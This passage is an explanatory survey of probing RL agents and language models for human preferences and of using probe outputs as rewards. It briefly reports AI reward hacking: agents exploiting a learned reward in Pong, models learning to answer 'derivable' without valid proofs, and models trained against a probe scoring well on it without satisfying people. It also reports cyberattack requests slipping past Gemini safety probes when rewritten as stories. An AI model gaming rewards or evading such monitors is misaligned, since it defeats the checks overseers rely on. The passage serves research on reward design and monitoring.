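| A box's | Trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The trained probes did much better in most cases, which is strong evidence that the agent uses the decoded paths. But the random results varied widely. For the agent's route, their standard deviation across five sets of weights was 33 to 38 percentage points, so some random pushes must have worked quite often, and a single random direction would have been a poor control.

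Bush and colleagues also used interventions to improve the agent's play. In another 200 levels, it always failed because it pushed a box into the entrance of a corridor it needed to enter. Adding the weights for a better path let it solve levels of this kind. In the second layer, edits to the agent's path were highly successful, but edits to the box's path did no better than random ones. The probes could still predict box movements from that layer about as well as from the others.

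Taufeeque and colleagues tested a similar agent on difficult standard levels and found a larger gap between probe performance and the success rate of edits. Their probe for box directions had an F1 score of 86.4%, and edits based on it changed the box's movement as intended in 49.3% of cases. For the agent's own direction, the F1 score was 72.3%, but edits worked in only 7.1% of cases.

The 7.1% is compatible with the success rates above 90% that Bush and colleagues found in levels with a simple choice between two routes. They also edited several squares, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current one, so information at the other squares may have conflicted with the edit.

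### Random pushes of equal length

In the study of agents that have to track a hidden machine, Allchin pushed the agent's activations along the direction a linear probe had found for the machine's state. If the agent uses that state, the machine's rules determine how its preferred action should change. As a control, Allchin pushed the activations the same distance in a random direction, to measure how often a disturbance of that size produces the predicted action by chance.

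In seven agents that had received extra training to predict the machine's state, pushing the activations along the probe's direction produced the predicted action in 32 to 68% of cases, compared with 0 to 21% for random directions. Five other agents learned from reward alone on a task where the sequence had to end in 101. A probe could decode the machine's state from their activations, but their reward was well below the best possible. Pushing along the probe's direction worked in 4 to 47% of cases, compared with 4 to 7% for random directions. Three of these agents beat the random directions and two did not, although all five had the same design, task and training method, so a researcher has to test each trained agent separately.

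### A test for the gridworld

Neither Wichers nor the 2021 follow-up reports an intervention, so their results don't show whether the gridworld agent uses what the probe detects. The obvious test is to push the agent's activations towards "angry" while the human is content and see whether the agent presses the fence button sooner.

The original satisfaction probe is not ideal for this test, because its "no" label covers both angry and frightened humans. Pushing the agent's activations towards "no" might partly push them towards representing frightened humans, and the agent doesn't need the fence when humans are frightened. A new probe should distinguish content humans from those who are angry or about to become angry.

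The last hidden layer is also a poor place to apply the push. If the Q-values are weighted sums of that layer's activations, with weights w_a for action a, adding a vector v changes Q(s, a) by w_a · v, which is the same in every state. A push that favours pressing would favour the apple button as much as the fence button, and one that favours moving left would do so even when the fence button is on the right. The network has to combine the human's mood with the button's position to send the agent to the fence button, so the push should be applied to an earlier layer, using a probe trained on that layer.

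The researcher would start from test states in which the human is content, the fence is off and the agent would not normally press the fence button for several steps. They would run the simulation twice from each state with the same random events, once normally and once with the push. An agent without memory recomputes its activations from every new image, so the researcher would have to repeat the push at each step. A reasonable length for the push is the distance between the average activations for content and angry humans. The researcher would then measure how much the push changes the number of steps before the agent presses the fence button.

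The researcher then repeats the runs with 99 random directions of the same length. If the probe's direction were no different from a random one, it would have a 1% chance of bringing the press forward the most. But random directions are a weak control in a wide layer, because most of their length may lie in directions that barely affect the agent's choice. A stricter control would also use the differences in activations between pairs of states where the humans are content, scaled to the same length. These directions reflect how the activations actually vary, for example with colour or position.

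| Push towards "angry" | Random pushes | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Fence sooner | Little change | The agent uses this direction, or one that correlates with it |
| Fence sooner | Fence equally soon | Any push of this size has the effect, so the result says nothing specific about anger |
| Little change | Little change | The agent doesn't use this direction, or the push is too weak |
| Another change in behaviour | Little change | The direction affects some other choice |

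A push towards "content" when the human is about to become angry should have the opposite effect and delay the fence.

If the fence does come sooner, the probe may still have found the agent's intention to press a button instead of anything about the human. The random button positions help distinguish the two. A direction that represents anger should make the agent go to the fence button, whichever side it is on, and press only when it gets there, whereas one that represents the intention to press would make the agent press wherever it is.

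The researcher can separate anger from the apple count only by changing the gridworld, for instance by giving humans visibly different levels of tolerance. The agent should then respond differently to the same number of apples depending on the human. Even then, the agent might be using only a forecast of apple-taking, not a broader representation of satisfaction.

If the push has no effect, the researcher can replace all of the layer's activations with those the agent produces when shown a real image of the same scene, but with the human about to become angry. In an agent without memory, everything after that layer depends on those activations, so the agent must act as it would if it had seen that image. If the replacement brings the fence forward and the probe's push does not, the layer contains the information but the push failed to reproduce it. The real activations also show what the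 push should have achieved. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) applies this standard to robot controllers, scoring an edit by how closely it approximates the result of a real change to the input.

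## Probing language models for human preferences

Researchers can probe a language model much as they probe a gridworld agent, but the labels and activations differ. The label usually records which of two replies a person preferred rather than whether the person is satisfied. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected such labels for the widely used HH-RLHF dataset. Crowdworkers talked with a language model that offered two replies at each step. Some asked for help and chose the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one, so the preferred reply in those conversations is the one they did not choose. The workers mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

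The usual score is the share of pairs in which the probe ranks the preferred reply higher, so random guessing gives 50%. This score resembles AUC, except that it only compares replies to the same request. A probe therefore can't raise its score by recognising which requests tend to get good replies.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a separate list of activations for each token. The researcher has to reduce these to one list per reply, usually by averaging them or taking the last token's.

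The reason to expect information about human preferences in a language model's activations is also different. A gridworld agent loses reward if it ignores the human, whereas a language model only learns to predict the next token during pretraining, the first stage of its training. It may still learn to distinguish good replies from bad ones, because the text it predicts includes people's reactions to both. Many models are then trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward comes from a reward model trained on people's choices.

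### Kirin's probes on HH-RLHF

Kirin probed Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. The main probes used the activations after the fourth run, averaged over the last 384 tokens of each conversation, which gives 2,048 numbers per reply. Kirin trained them on 32,000 pairs and tested them on 8,000 others. These are the results from the third version of the study, published in November 2026:

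| Predictor | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Choose the longer reply | 51.8% |
| Choose the reply whose activations have the larger norm | 52.9% |
| Linear rule using differences in length and norm | 52.9% |
| Linear probe, all 2,048 units | 61.5% |
| Linear probe, 512 combined values | 62.5% |
| Small network that scores each reply separately | 64.9% |
| Small network that reads both replies together | 65.6% |

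(The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared activations. The 512 combined values come from principal component analysis, and both small networks used them too.)

The network that scores each reply separately beat the main linear probe by 3.3 points, but about one point of this came from using the 512 values. On identical inputs, it beat a linear probe by 2.3 points (95% interval 1.5 to 3.1). This smaller gain comes from nonlinearity alone, unlike Wichers's gap between 0.88 and 0.93.

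The simple rules show that the probes don't just pick the longer reply. Kirin notes that the rules don't measure how much the probes rely on length in other ways. The rules are also much weaker than an observation baseline. Kirin didn't train a predictor on the words themselves or probe an untrained network. The results therefore show that the activations contain some information about preferences, but not that the model's training made that information easier to extract.

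A score of 61.5% is low, but people often disagree about these replies too. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, cite an agreement rate of about 63% between annotators on HH-RLHF and suggest that probes scoring around 60% are close to the ceiling. The ceiling could be anywhere between 63% and 75.5%, depending on how disagreement is spread across pairs. If people agreed completely on 26% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, the best possible predictor would score 63%, and the paper's suggestion would be right. If every pair were equally hard, each person would choose the more popular reply with probability 0.755, because 0.755² + 0.245² ≈ 0.63, and a predictor that always chose that reply would score 75.5%.

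Kirin's network already exceeds the lower figure. A fully trained reward model in *InfAlign* (2024) was 77.7% accurate on the helpfulness pairs, where agreement is presumably higher. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of HH-RLHF's labels are noise. If that noise were random, no predictor could score above 61%, so either the estimate is too high or some of the noise is predictable.

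Predictable noise would be a problem because a probe could learn the annotators' habits instead of their preferences. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators often have no real opinion or make one up on the spot. The researchers found systematic inconsistency in two datasets, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts.

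### Scores for single replies and comparisons between replies

Kirin also asked whether the model represents preference as a value each reply has on its own or only as a comparison between two replies. Rock-paper-scissors allows only comparisons, because each hand beats one other and loses to another. The first version of the study claimed that the model stores preference as a comparison, because a probe trained on differences between replies did far better than one trained on single replies.

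A linear probe can't settle this. If h_A and h_B are the activations for the two replies, a probe on their difference computes

w · (h_A − h_B) = w · h_A − w · h_B

The right-hand side is the difference between the two replies' scores. A linear probe trained on single replies ranks a pair in the same way, so the two probes differ only in how they learn w. On the same test pairs, the probe trained on differences scored 61.5% and the one trained on single replies scored 60.8%, a gap small enough to be chance.

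Neither probe can represent a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. If A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then A must score higher than C. A nonlinear network that scores replies separately has the same limit, but one that reads both replies together does not. Kirin therefore compared two networks:

f(h_A) − f(h_B) and ½[g(h_A, h_B) − g(h_B, h_A)]

The subtraction in the second formula ensures that swapping the replies only reverses the sign of the score. Before training either network, Kirin decided how to judge the result. If the 95% interval for the second network's lead was entirely above zero, reading the replies together would count as an advantage. If the interval was entirely below one point, any advantage would count as smaller than one point. Otherwise the result would be inconclusive.

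The lead was 0.7 points, with an interval from 0.0 to 1.4, so the result was inconclusive. The leads were −0.3 and 0.0 in two secondary comparisons, one with activations from all four runs through the layers and one with another version of Ouro, and both intervals were below one point. Both networks in the main comparison used the smallest size and strongest weight penalty that Kirin tried, so settings outside that range might have worked better.

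HH-RLHF is poorly suited to this question because a pair of replies can't form a cycle. A more direct test would have people compare three or more replies to the same request, then check whether a probe that reads two replies together could predict any cycles in their choices.

### Three errors in the earlier versions

The first version of Kirin's study reported much higher scores, and the second corrected them but introduced an error of its own.

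| Error | Reported | Corrected | Cheap check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The preferred reply always came first in the test | 95.2% | 64.7% | Score every pair in both orders |
| Training and test rows came from the same pairs | 84.5% | 61.5% | Split by pair and count the pairs on both sides |
| Shortening the text removed the replies | 56.5% | 60.6% | Keep the end of the text, count identical inputs and score ties as half |

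The 95.2% came from a network with 4.7 million parameters that took both replies as input and gave a positive score if it rated the first higher. Kirin had trained it with the replies in random order but tested it with the preferred reply always first. A rerun of that test gave 94.9%. When Kirin swapped the replies, accuracy fell to 19.2%, because in 75.8% of pairs the network picked whichever reply came first.

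The score is the sum of a part that depends on the replies' content and a part that depends on their order. The order part averaged +1.26. Suppose the content part for some pair is −0.5, so the network ranks the wrong reply higher on content. With the preferred reply first, the total is 1.26 − 0.5 = 0.76, which is positive, so the pair counts as correct. Averaging over both orders removes the order part, and accuracy is then 64.7%.

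Version 1 included a check for this bias, but the check could not detect it. Kirin swapped the replies in 100 pairs and found a correlation of −0.94 between the scores in the two orders. This seemed reassuring, but adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation.

The bias also led to a false explanation of how the network learned. Under the original test, accuracy rose from 83% after the first round of training to 95% after the second, then fell to 62% by the fifth. Version 1 said a learning-rate schedule had stopped training at the best moment. With both orders scored, accuracy rose slowly from 63.7% to 65.3% without peaking.

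The 84.5% came from a linear probe. For each pair of replies, Kirin made one row from the difference between them and another from the same difference with its sign reversed, then split the rows at random between training and testing. If the probe learned to give a training row a positive score, it automatically gave the reversed row a negative score, which was the right answer.

The same mistake had the opposite effect on the probe for single replies, which scored only 21.75%. For 74% of the test replies, the other reply from the pair was in the training set. The two replies shared a conversation but had opposite labels, so a probe that had learned to identify the conversation predicted the wrong label. Version 1 presented this score as its main evidence that preference exists only as a comparison, but a score so far below chance should have prompted a search for leakage.

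Bai and colleagues collected a choice at each step of a conversation, so several pairs can share the same opening. Even splitting the data by pair may therefore leak text between the training and test sets.

Version 2 fixed the first two errors but limited the probe's input to the first 384 tokens. The two texts in an HH-RLHF pair differ only in the final reply, which this limit removed from many long conversations. As a result, 649 of the 8,000 test pairs had identical inputs, including 34 whose full texts were also identical. The probe gave both texts in each of these pairs the same score, and the test counted every tie as an error. Counting each tie as half correct raises the accuracy from 56.5% to 60.6%. An accuracy of 56.5% looks plausible for a difficult task, so this error was harder to notice than the others.

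### Other models and datasets

Kirin's results come from one model family and one dataset. Galatolo and Beloucif trained linear probes on three other families, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3, with only 500 labelled pairs. On HH-RLHF, their probes on pretrained models were 58 to 62% accurate, about as accurate as Kirin's probe, which was trained on 32,000 pairs. This may be because Kirin averaged the activations over the conversation as well as the reply. When Galatolo and Beloucif averaged over the whole input, preferred and rejected replies were indistinguishable in their plots.

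The probes' accuracy depended more on the dataset than on the model. It was 60 to 63% on the UltraFeedback dataset and 75 to 79% on Nectar. But Nectar's rankings come from GPT-4, so the higher accuracy doesn't mean that the probes predicted people's preferences better. Differences in length between replies also appeared to affect the probes' errors on Nectar.

Galatolo and Beloucif also probed the same models after training on human preferences, and accuracy changed by less than three points in every case. Most of what the probes detect therefore seems to come from learning to predict text. The pretrained models are the closest equivalent here to Wichers's no-penalty agents, since they had never received a reward that depended on whether people liked their replies.

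Preference training may remove some of the information about preferences from a model's activations. The PRISM dataset contains preferences from people with many cultural backgrounds. The average activations for preferred and rejected PRISM replies differed clearly in a pretrained Llama model, but much less after standard preference training. Probing for a particular group's preferences might therefore work better on the pretrained model.

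The probes also detected information that the models didn't use when asked directly. When Galatolo and Beloucif asked five models which HH-RLHF reply was better, accuracy was between 47 and 51%, even for a model with 14 billion parameters.

### Learned feedback patterns

In an earlier study, *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) looked for what RLHF adds to a model. They defined a learned feedback pattern as a change in a model's activations that arises during RLHF and improves the model's performance on the training task. They wanted to measure how closely these patterns match the feedback that produced them.

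In their main task, Marks and colleagues trained three small models to write positive completions of film reviews. The reward came from a list of words that people had rated from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). They selected the five layers whose weights had changed most and trained a sparse autoencoder on each. A sparse autoencoder has a penalty that keeps most of its internal values at zero, which tends to make the remaining ones easier to interpret. They then fed the outputs of the five autoencoders into a linear probe.

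The probe's labels came from sets of three sentences, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". The label for the "great" sentence was the distance between its activations and those for the "okay" sentence. The label for the "awful" sentence was its distance from the "okay" sentence, with a minus sign. The researchers trained the probe to predict these labels and compared its predictions with the human ratings.

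The ratings and predictions barely agreed on the order of the words. Marks and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.093 for the best model and 0.042 and 0.023 for the others. Ignoring ties, 0.093 means that about 55% of pairs were in the same order. The best model's correlation was weak but statistically significant, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The probes were better at telling positive words from negative ones, putting 76 to 82% of positive words and 84 to 92% of negative words on the correct side of zero.

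Marks and colleagues also trained four models on HH-RLHF or on a dataset that rewards toxic replies, and their probes were 99.8 to 100% accurate. They had another language model grade texts for toxicity, danger and bias, then produce positive, neutral and negative rewrites. The probe had to tell the positive rewrites from the negative ones, which is much easier than predicting which of two ordinary replies a person chose, so these scores are not comparable with Kirin's 61.5%. In one model, a single direction accounted for 97% of the variation in the probe's input and largely separated the positive and negative rewrites.

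The main baseline was an untrained regression. Applying the same probe to each model before RLHF would better test whether RLHF created the patterns, because even a pretrained model can probably distinguish "great" from "awful". Marks and colleagues also used GPT-4 to identify autoencoder features related to the film-review task, then set those features to zero. The average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in one model and from 2.07 to 1.96 in another, and stayed at 1.43 in the third.

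### Probing reward models

Reward models are an obvious place to look for human preferences because they learn to predict people's choices. A typical reward model is a language model whose final layer computes a weighted sum of the last token's activations, r = w · h. The single number r doesn't show whether a reply scored well because it was correct, harmless or just long.

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MRMBench, a benchmark built to separate these qualities. It freezes a reward model and trains a linear probe on h for each of six dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each probe is trained on about 10,000 to 15,000 labelled replies. The easy version has two labels per dimension, such as "harmful" and "harmless", and the hard version adds a third in between.

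One of the best reward models, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, averaged 79.6% on the easy version and 67.0% on the hard one. A baseline built on the same language model averaged 75.2% and 62.0%. No reward model was among the best on all six dimensions.

Some of the high scores may reflect uneven labels. Five of the 16 models in the main comparison scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, probably because some of their probes gave the most common label every time.

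Huo and colleagues also tested whether the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is. They trained ten reward models on different amounts of data and used each to train a language model. On every dimension, the reward model's accuracy on the hard version correlated above 0.8 with how often the trained model's replies beat the original model's. More data would probably improve both numbers, so the benchmark may partly measure how much data each reward model received.

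They then used the activations to decide when to trust a reward. During training, they discarded replies whose activations were far from all the typical examples of the six dimensions. The trained model's win rate rose from 57.3% to 62.5%, while discarding the same number of replies at random lowered it to 54.3%.

### The model's own preferences

A probe that predicts a language model's own choices doesn't necessarily predict what people want. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks and recorded which task each model chose to do. From these choices they calculated a utility for each task, which is higher the more often the model chooses it. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the activations at the end of the task description. The labels include no human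 preferences. The value units that Xu and colleagues found predict a third quantity, whether the model will succeed.

On new tasks, the correlation between the probes' predicted utilities and the actual utilities was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic out of training, the correlation on that topic was still 0.83 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen. The probes beat a baseline trained on a separate model's encoding of the task text, so they used more than a general description of the task's content.

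Gilg and colleagues call the probe's weights a preference vector. To test whether Gemma uses it, they added the vector to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. The chance that Gemma chose a given task ranged from about 1% to 99%, depending on the vector's sign and strength. Random vectors of the same size had no effect. The same method had no comparable effect on Qwen, so the evidence that a model uses the vector comes only from Gemma.

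The vector's scores also changed when a prompt gave the model a persona. In Gemma, harmless responses scored 4.52 points higher than harmful ones without a persona prompt, but 1.15 points lower when the prompt described an evil persona. The text baseline still scored harmless responses higher. In Qwen, the gap narrowed but did not reverse.

The conference abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* describes the representation as largely shared across personas, but the revised paper claims only that some information transfers. The probe trained without a persona predicted the evil persona's utilities with a correlation of 0.24, which is weak but better than the −0.15 correlation between the model's normal utilities and the evil persona's. Almost nothing transferred between the normal Qwen model and a version fine-tuned to be sadistic.

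A probe trained on human preferences could rely on the model's own preferences, because a helpful assistant and the people who trained it probably favour many of the same replies. The evil persona can help test this, because it can reverse the model's preference between harmful and harmless replies without changing which reply people prefer. If the probe's rankings also reverse, the probe was probably tracking the model's preferences.

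## Using the probe's output as a reward

Wichers presents the satisfaction probe as one part of a larger plan, in which the probe's output becomes the agent's reward. The plan is a cycle:

1. Train the agent on an initial reward that captures only imperfectly what people want.
2. Once the agent represents the human's satisfaction, label some states and fit a probe to its activations.
3. Replace the reward with the probe's output.
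4. Train the agent further on the new reward.
5. Fit a new probe to the retrained agent and repeat.

Wichers did not test using the probe's output as a reward. Christiano and colleagues had already shown that a learned reward can be used to train an agent, so he focused on extracting one and listed retraining the agent as future work.

The cycle doesn't guarantee that each probe will be better than the last. An agent trained on a probe's output has to distinguish states that the probe scores differently, whether or not the human feels differently in them. If the first probe mistakes frightened humans for content ones, training on its output doesn't encourage the agent to learn the difference. Correcting the mistake requires new labels for states the probe gets wrong.

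### The gridworld with the probe as reward

The human in the gridworld gets angry only when the agent takes too many apples. If the probe's output p were the whole reward, an agent that never took an apple could keep the human content and earn close to the maximum at every step. It would also be useless for collecting apples. The researcher therefore has to keep the task reward and add the probe's output to it:

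r = r_task + λp

The constant λ sets how many apples one step of satisfaction is worth. Suppose each apple earns a reward of 1, there are 20 steps left, and the human tolerates losing five apples but stays angry for the rest of the episode after a sixth. Suppose also that p falls by 0.02 with each of the first five apples and by 0.8 with the sixth. Ignoring the fence and any apples the human takes back, the sixth apple lowers the satisfaction reward by 20 × 0.8λ = 16λ, so the agent leaves it if λ is above about 0.06. Each of the first five lowers it by 0.4λ, so if λ is above 2.5, the agent won't take even these, which the human doesn't mind losing.

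A good AUC doesn't guarantee that a suitable λ exists. If p fell by 0.15 with every apple, including the sixth, satisfied states would always score higher than unsatisfied ones, so the AUC would be 1. But the penalty would be 3λ for every apple, so the agent would take either all six or none. Unlike AUC, a reward depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Before using a probe as a reward, a researcher should check its calibration, meaning whether the human is satisfied in about 70% of the states where p is 0.7.

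The reward also depends on how the label is defined. Wichers labels a frightened human as unsatisfied, so using the fence lowers the satisfaction reward. If the label recorded only anger, the agent could earn that reward by scaring the human away.

The researcher could easily test the plan in simulation. They could train one agent with the probe's output in the mixture, one with the output of an image predictor trained on the same labels, and one with the true labels, then compare how many apples each agent collects and how often the human is actually satisfied.

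### A changed network and unfamiliar states

Training on the new reward changes the agent's hidden activations, so the old probe's score can change even though the human's mood hasn't.

An old probe sometimes still works after a model's behaviour has changed a lot. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained language models to decide whether a conclusion follows from a set of facts and rules. The models were rewarded for answering "derivable" even without a valid proof, and in some runs they learned to give that answer nearly every time. In one version of the task, a linear probe fitted before this training could still read the correct answer from the activations. But the reward did not depend on the probe, so it gave the models no direct incentive to change what the probe read.

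The retrained agent also reaches states that the labelled sample didn't contain. An error on one state in a thousand barely lowers a probe's accuracy in an ordinary test, but if the probe is used as a reward and wrongly gives that state a high score, the agent may learn to spend the whole episode there.

Christiano and colleagues saw agents exploit a reward model in this way when they trained it only on comparisons from the beginning of training. On the Atari game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long, repetitive rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward. Their standard method instead collected comparisons throughout training, at a rate that halved each time total steps doubled.

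A probe can also fail on unfamiliar inputs even when the network it reads hasn't changed. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Most of the probes learned only from short prompts. The researchers then tested them on very long prompts, in which the request came before, after or between large amounts of computer code.

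| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, highest-scoring ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

(An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token.)

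The linear probe fails because averaging dilutes the signal. If 100 tokens in a 900,000-token prompt contain the request, they make up about 0.01% of the average. Scoring each short window separately and keeping the highest score mostly solves this. Training on long prompts works slightly better but takes 22 times as much compute.

Kramár and colleagues could design the window probe because they knew how the inputs would change. The probe missed 2.4% of attacks disguised with known tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, but 42.5% of those that another Gemini model had rewritten as part of a story. Someone who retrains an agent doesn't know which new states the agent will reach, so a repair designed for one kind of change may not be enough.

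Some changes in a probe's inputs barely reduce its performance. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a safety probe trained on the intermediate steps of an image generator. When a policy trained by reinforcement learning steered the generator into new states, the probe's AUC fell only from 0.96 to 0.94.

### Frozen copies, refitting and fresh labels

There are several ways to keep the probe working while the agent trains, and they solve different parts of the problem.

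| Remedy | Changed activations | Unfamiliar states | New human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the probe read a frozen copy of the agent | Solved | Not solved | None |
| Refit the probe on the old labelled states | Solved if the layer still holds the information | Not solved | None |
| Label the new agent's states and refit | Solved if the layer still holds the information | Reduced | Some in every round |

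With a frozen copy, every state goes through two networks, which takes some extra computing. The agent in training chooses the action, while the copy computes the activations for the probe. Further training doesn't change the copy, so the agent can affect the probe's score only by reaching different states. However, because the copy doesn't learn, it may not distinguish two kinds of dissatisfaction that the original agent never needed to tell apart, even if the agent in training encounters both.

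If the observations were saved, the researcher can refit the probe on old labels by running those observations through the current network and training the probe on the new activations. This requires no new human labelling, but the labelled states still come from the old agent's behaviour.

Of the remedies in the table, only fresh labels provide information about the new states, but collecting them could take as many labels as the probe was meant to save. Ten rounds, each with 50 labels for training and 100 for choosing settings, would take 1,500 labels, more than twice the 700 comparisons that Christiano and colleagues used for a simulated robot task. Choosing settings only in the first round would reduce the total to 600, not counting any labels for testing.

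A researcher could also ask for labels only where the probe is uncertain. Kramár and colleagues tried a similar method, with a language model in place of a person. Sending the roughly 8% of prompts with intermediate probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Gemini alone, although these estimates had large uncertainty. The method doesn't help when the probe is confidently wrong, as it may be in a state that an agent has learned to exploit.

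These remedies can be combined. Within each round, the probe can run on a frozen copy of the agent. Between rounds, the researcher can label new states, freeze the retrained agent and fit a new probe to it. This is close to Wichers's original cycle, with fresh labels added.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, refit a reward model without new human labels. Their reward model reads each reply's text and the current activations of the language model being trained. After every training step, they treat the highest- and lowest-scoring replies to each prompt as preferred and rejected, and update a small part of the reward model.

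The experiment used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a benchmark that compares the model's replies with those of a reference model, correcting for length. The model trained with the method won 34.5% of comparisons, while one trained with a frozen reward model that used only the text won 28.4%. When the reward model used the activations but was never refitted, the win rate was 24.4%. That last figure doesn't measure how quickly a fitted probe goes out of date, because the part of the reward model that processed the activations had never been trained to use them.

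The reward model's accuracy on separate preference pairs also rose, from 72.3% for the text-only version to 78.6% after refitting. But the new labels came from the model's own scores, so if it confidently scores the wrong reply higher, refitting will reinforce the mistake, whereas a person could correct it.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) discusses how training against a probe can teach a model to score well on the probe instead of satisfying the person's preferences.

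### Probes as rewards for factual accuracy

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) have come closest to carrying out Wichers's proposal. In *Features as Rewards*, they used probes to train the language model Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false claims (hallucinations) in long answers.

One probe locates the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates the probability that each claim is false. If the estimate is at least 0.7, the model must keep, retract or correct the claim. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and these scores are the main part of the reward in reinforcement learning. During training, all four probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model.

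Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so Prasad and colleagues also had to keep the model from relying on retractions, the equivalent of never taking apples. They capped the reward for retractions at 0.65 and adjusted it during training to keep retractions near 40% of the total. The frozen model also judged the replies, and unreadable ones received −0.2 and vague ones zero, whatever the probes' scores. Another penalty discouraged the model from moving too far from a reference version of itself.

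The trained model didn't avoid false claims by making fewer claims. Without inserted corrections, it averaged 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Prasad and colleagues divide this into three parts:

- 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place.
- 35 points came from inserting retractions and corrections while the model was still writing, which reduced false claims in the rest of the answer.
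- 13 points came from retractions and corrections that dealt with the false claims themselves.

Only the 10 points remain when the trained model runs without the probes. The 58% also relies on generating 32 possible retractions or corrections for each suspected false claim and using the probes to choose one. The original model, with no reinforcement learning, achieved a reduction of about 31% when the probes flagged its claims and its own corrections went into the answer. Much of the benefit therefore came from using the probes while the model was writing, rather than as a reward.

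Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps with Gemini 2.5 Pro and web search would have cost $344,064. Computing them with the probes cost about $3,818, roughly 90 times less. These figures cover only the rewards, not the labels used to train the probes. Training used 489,260 labelled examples for the correction probe and 138,498 for the retraction probe, so the experiment doesn't show that a few dozen labels are enough to build a reward.

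Prasad and colleagues do provide some evidence about changed activations. After training, they used the reward probes to choose among 32 candidates, reading the activations of either the original model or the trained one. Success rates were essentially the same, although they checked this with only one random seed. Training lasted 360 steps, and a longer run might change the activations more.

The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and concern factual accuracy, not people's satisfaction. Gemini also graded the final results with similar prompts and tools, so a consistent mistake could affect both the reward and the evaluation. The researchers checked samples by hand to limit this problem. Human preferences would probably give a noisier reward, since Kirin's best probe ranked only 65.6% of reply pairs correctly.

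### Other routes from activations to a reward

The probe can read an entirely different model from the one being trained. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on a frozen model, Qwen3-1.7B. The probe predicts whether an answer to a science question meets each criterion on a list, and the reward is a weighted combination of these predictions.

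Training on this reward raised a model's score on the criteria from 0.232 to 0.643. Training on rewards from an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts led to a score of 0.594, and computing those rewards took 10.7 times as long. Wichers's argument doesn't apply to the separate model, which isn't affected by the outcome of the task. The probe's labels came from GPT-4o, so this experiment doesn't test human satisfaction either.

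*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) describes a method that needs at most 130 labelled examples and trains no probe. It uses the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information between tokens. The researchers run the examples through the model, average each head's output at the last token, and search for a set of heads whose averages help the model judge replies. To score a new reply, they insert those averages into the chosen heads and ask the model whether the reply meets the criteria. The reward is the probability that the model answers "Yes".

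On RewardBench, a set of reply pairs for testing reward models, the method chose the better reply in 77.2% of pairs with the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-VL. Asking the same model directly gave 72.0%, and fine-tuning it on the same number of examples gave 73.6%. With only 12 examples, the method scored 76.1%. It helped less where a few examples can't define the task well. On the benchmark's hard chat questions, for example, it scored 57.1%, compared with 58.6% from asking the model directly.

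The method can also help correct a known weakness in a reward. Language models often favour long answers, so the researchers made the wrong answers longer. When asked directly, Qwen2.5-VL preferred the correct answer in only 1.4% of pairs, but using the method with 80 examples of such pairs raised that to 78.4%. LLaVA-OneVision reached only 49.2% with the same procedure, no better than guessing. The main experiments measure how well the method ranks existing replies and don't train a model on its scores, so they don't show whether the reward would remain reliable once a model had learned to maximise it.
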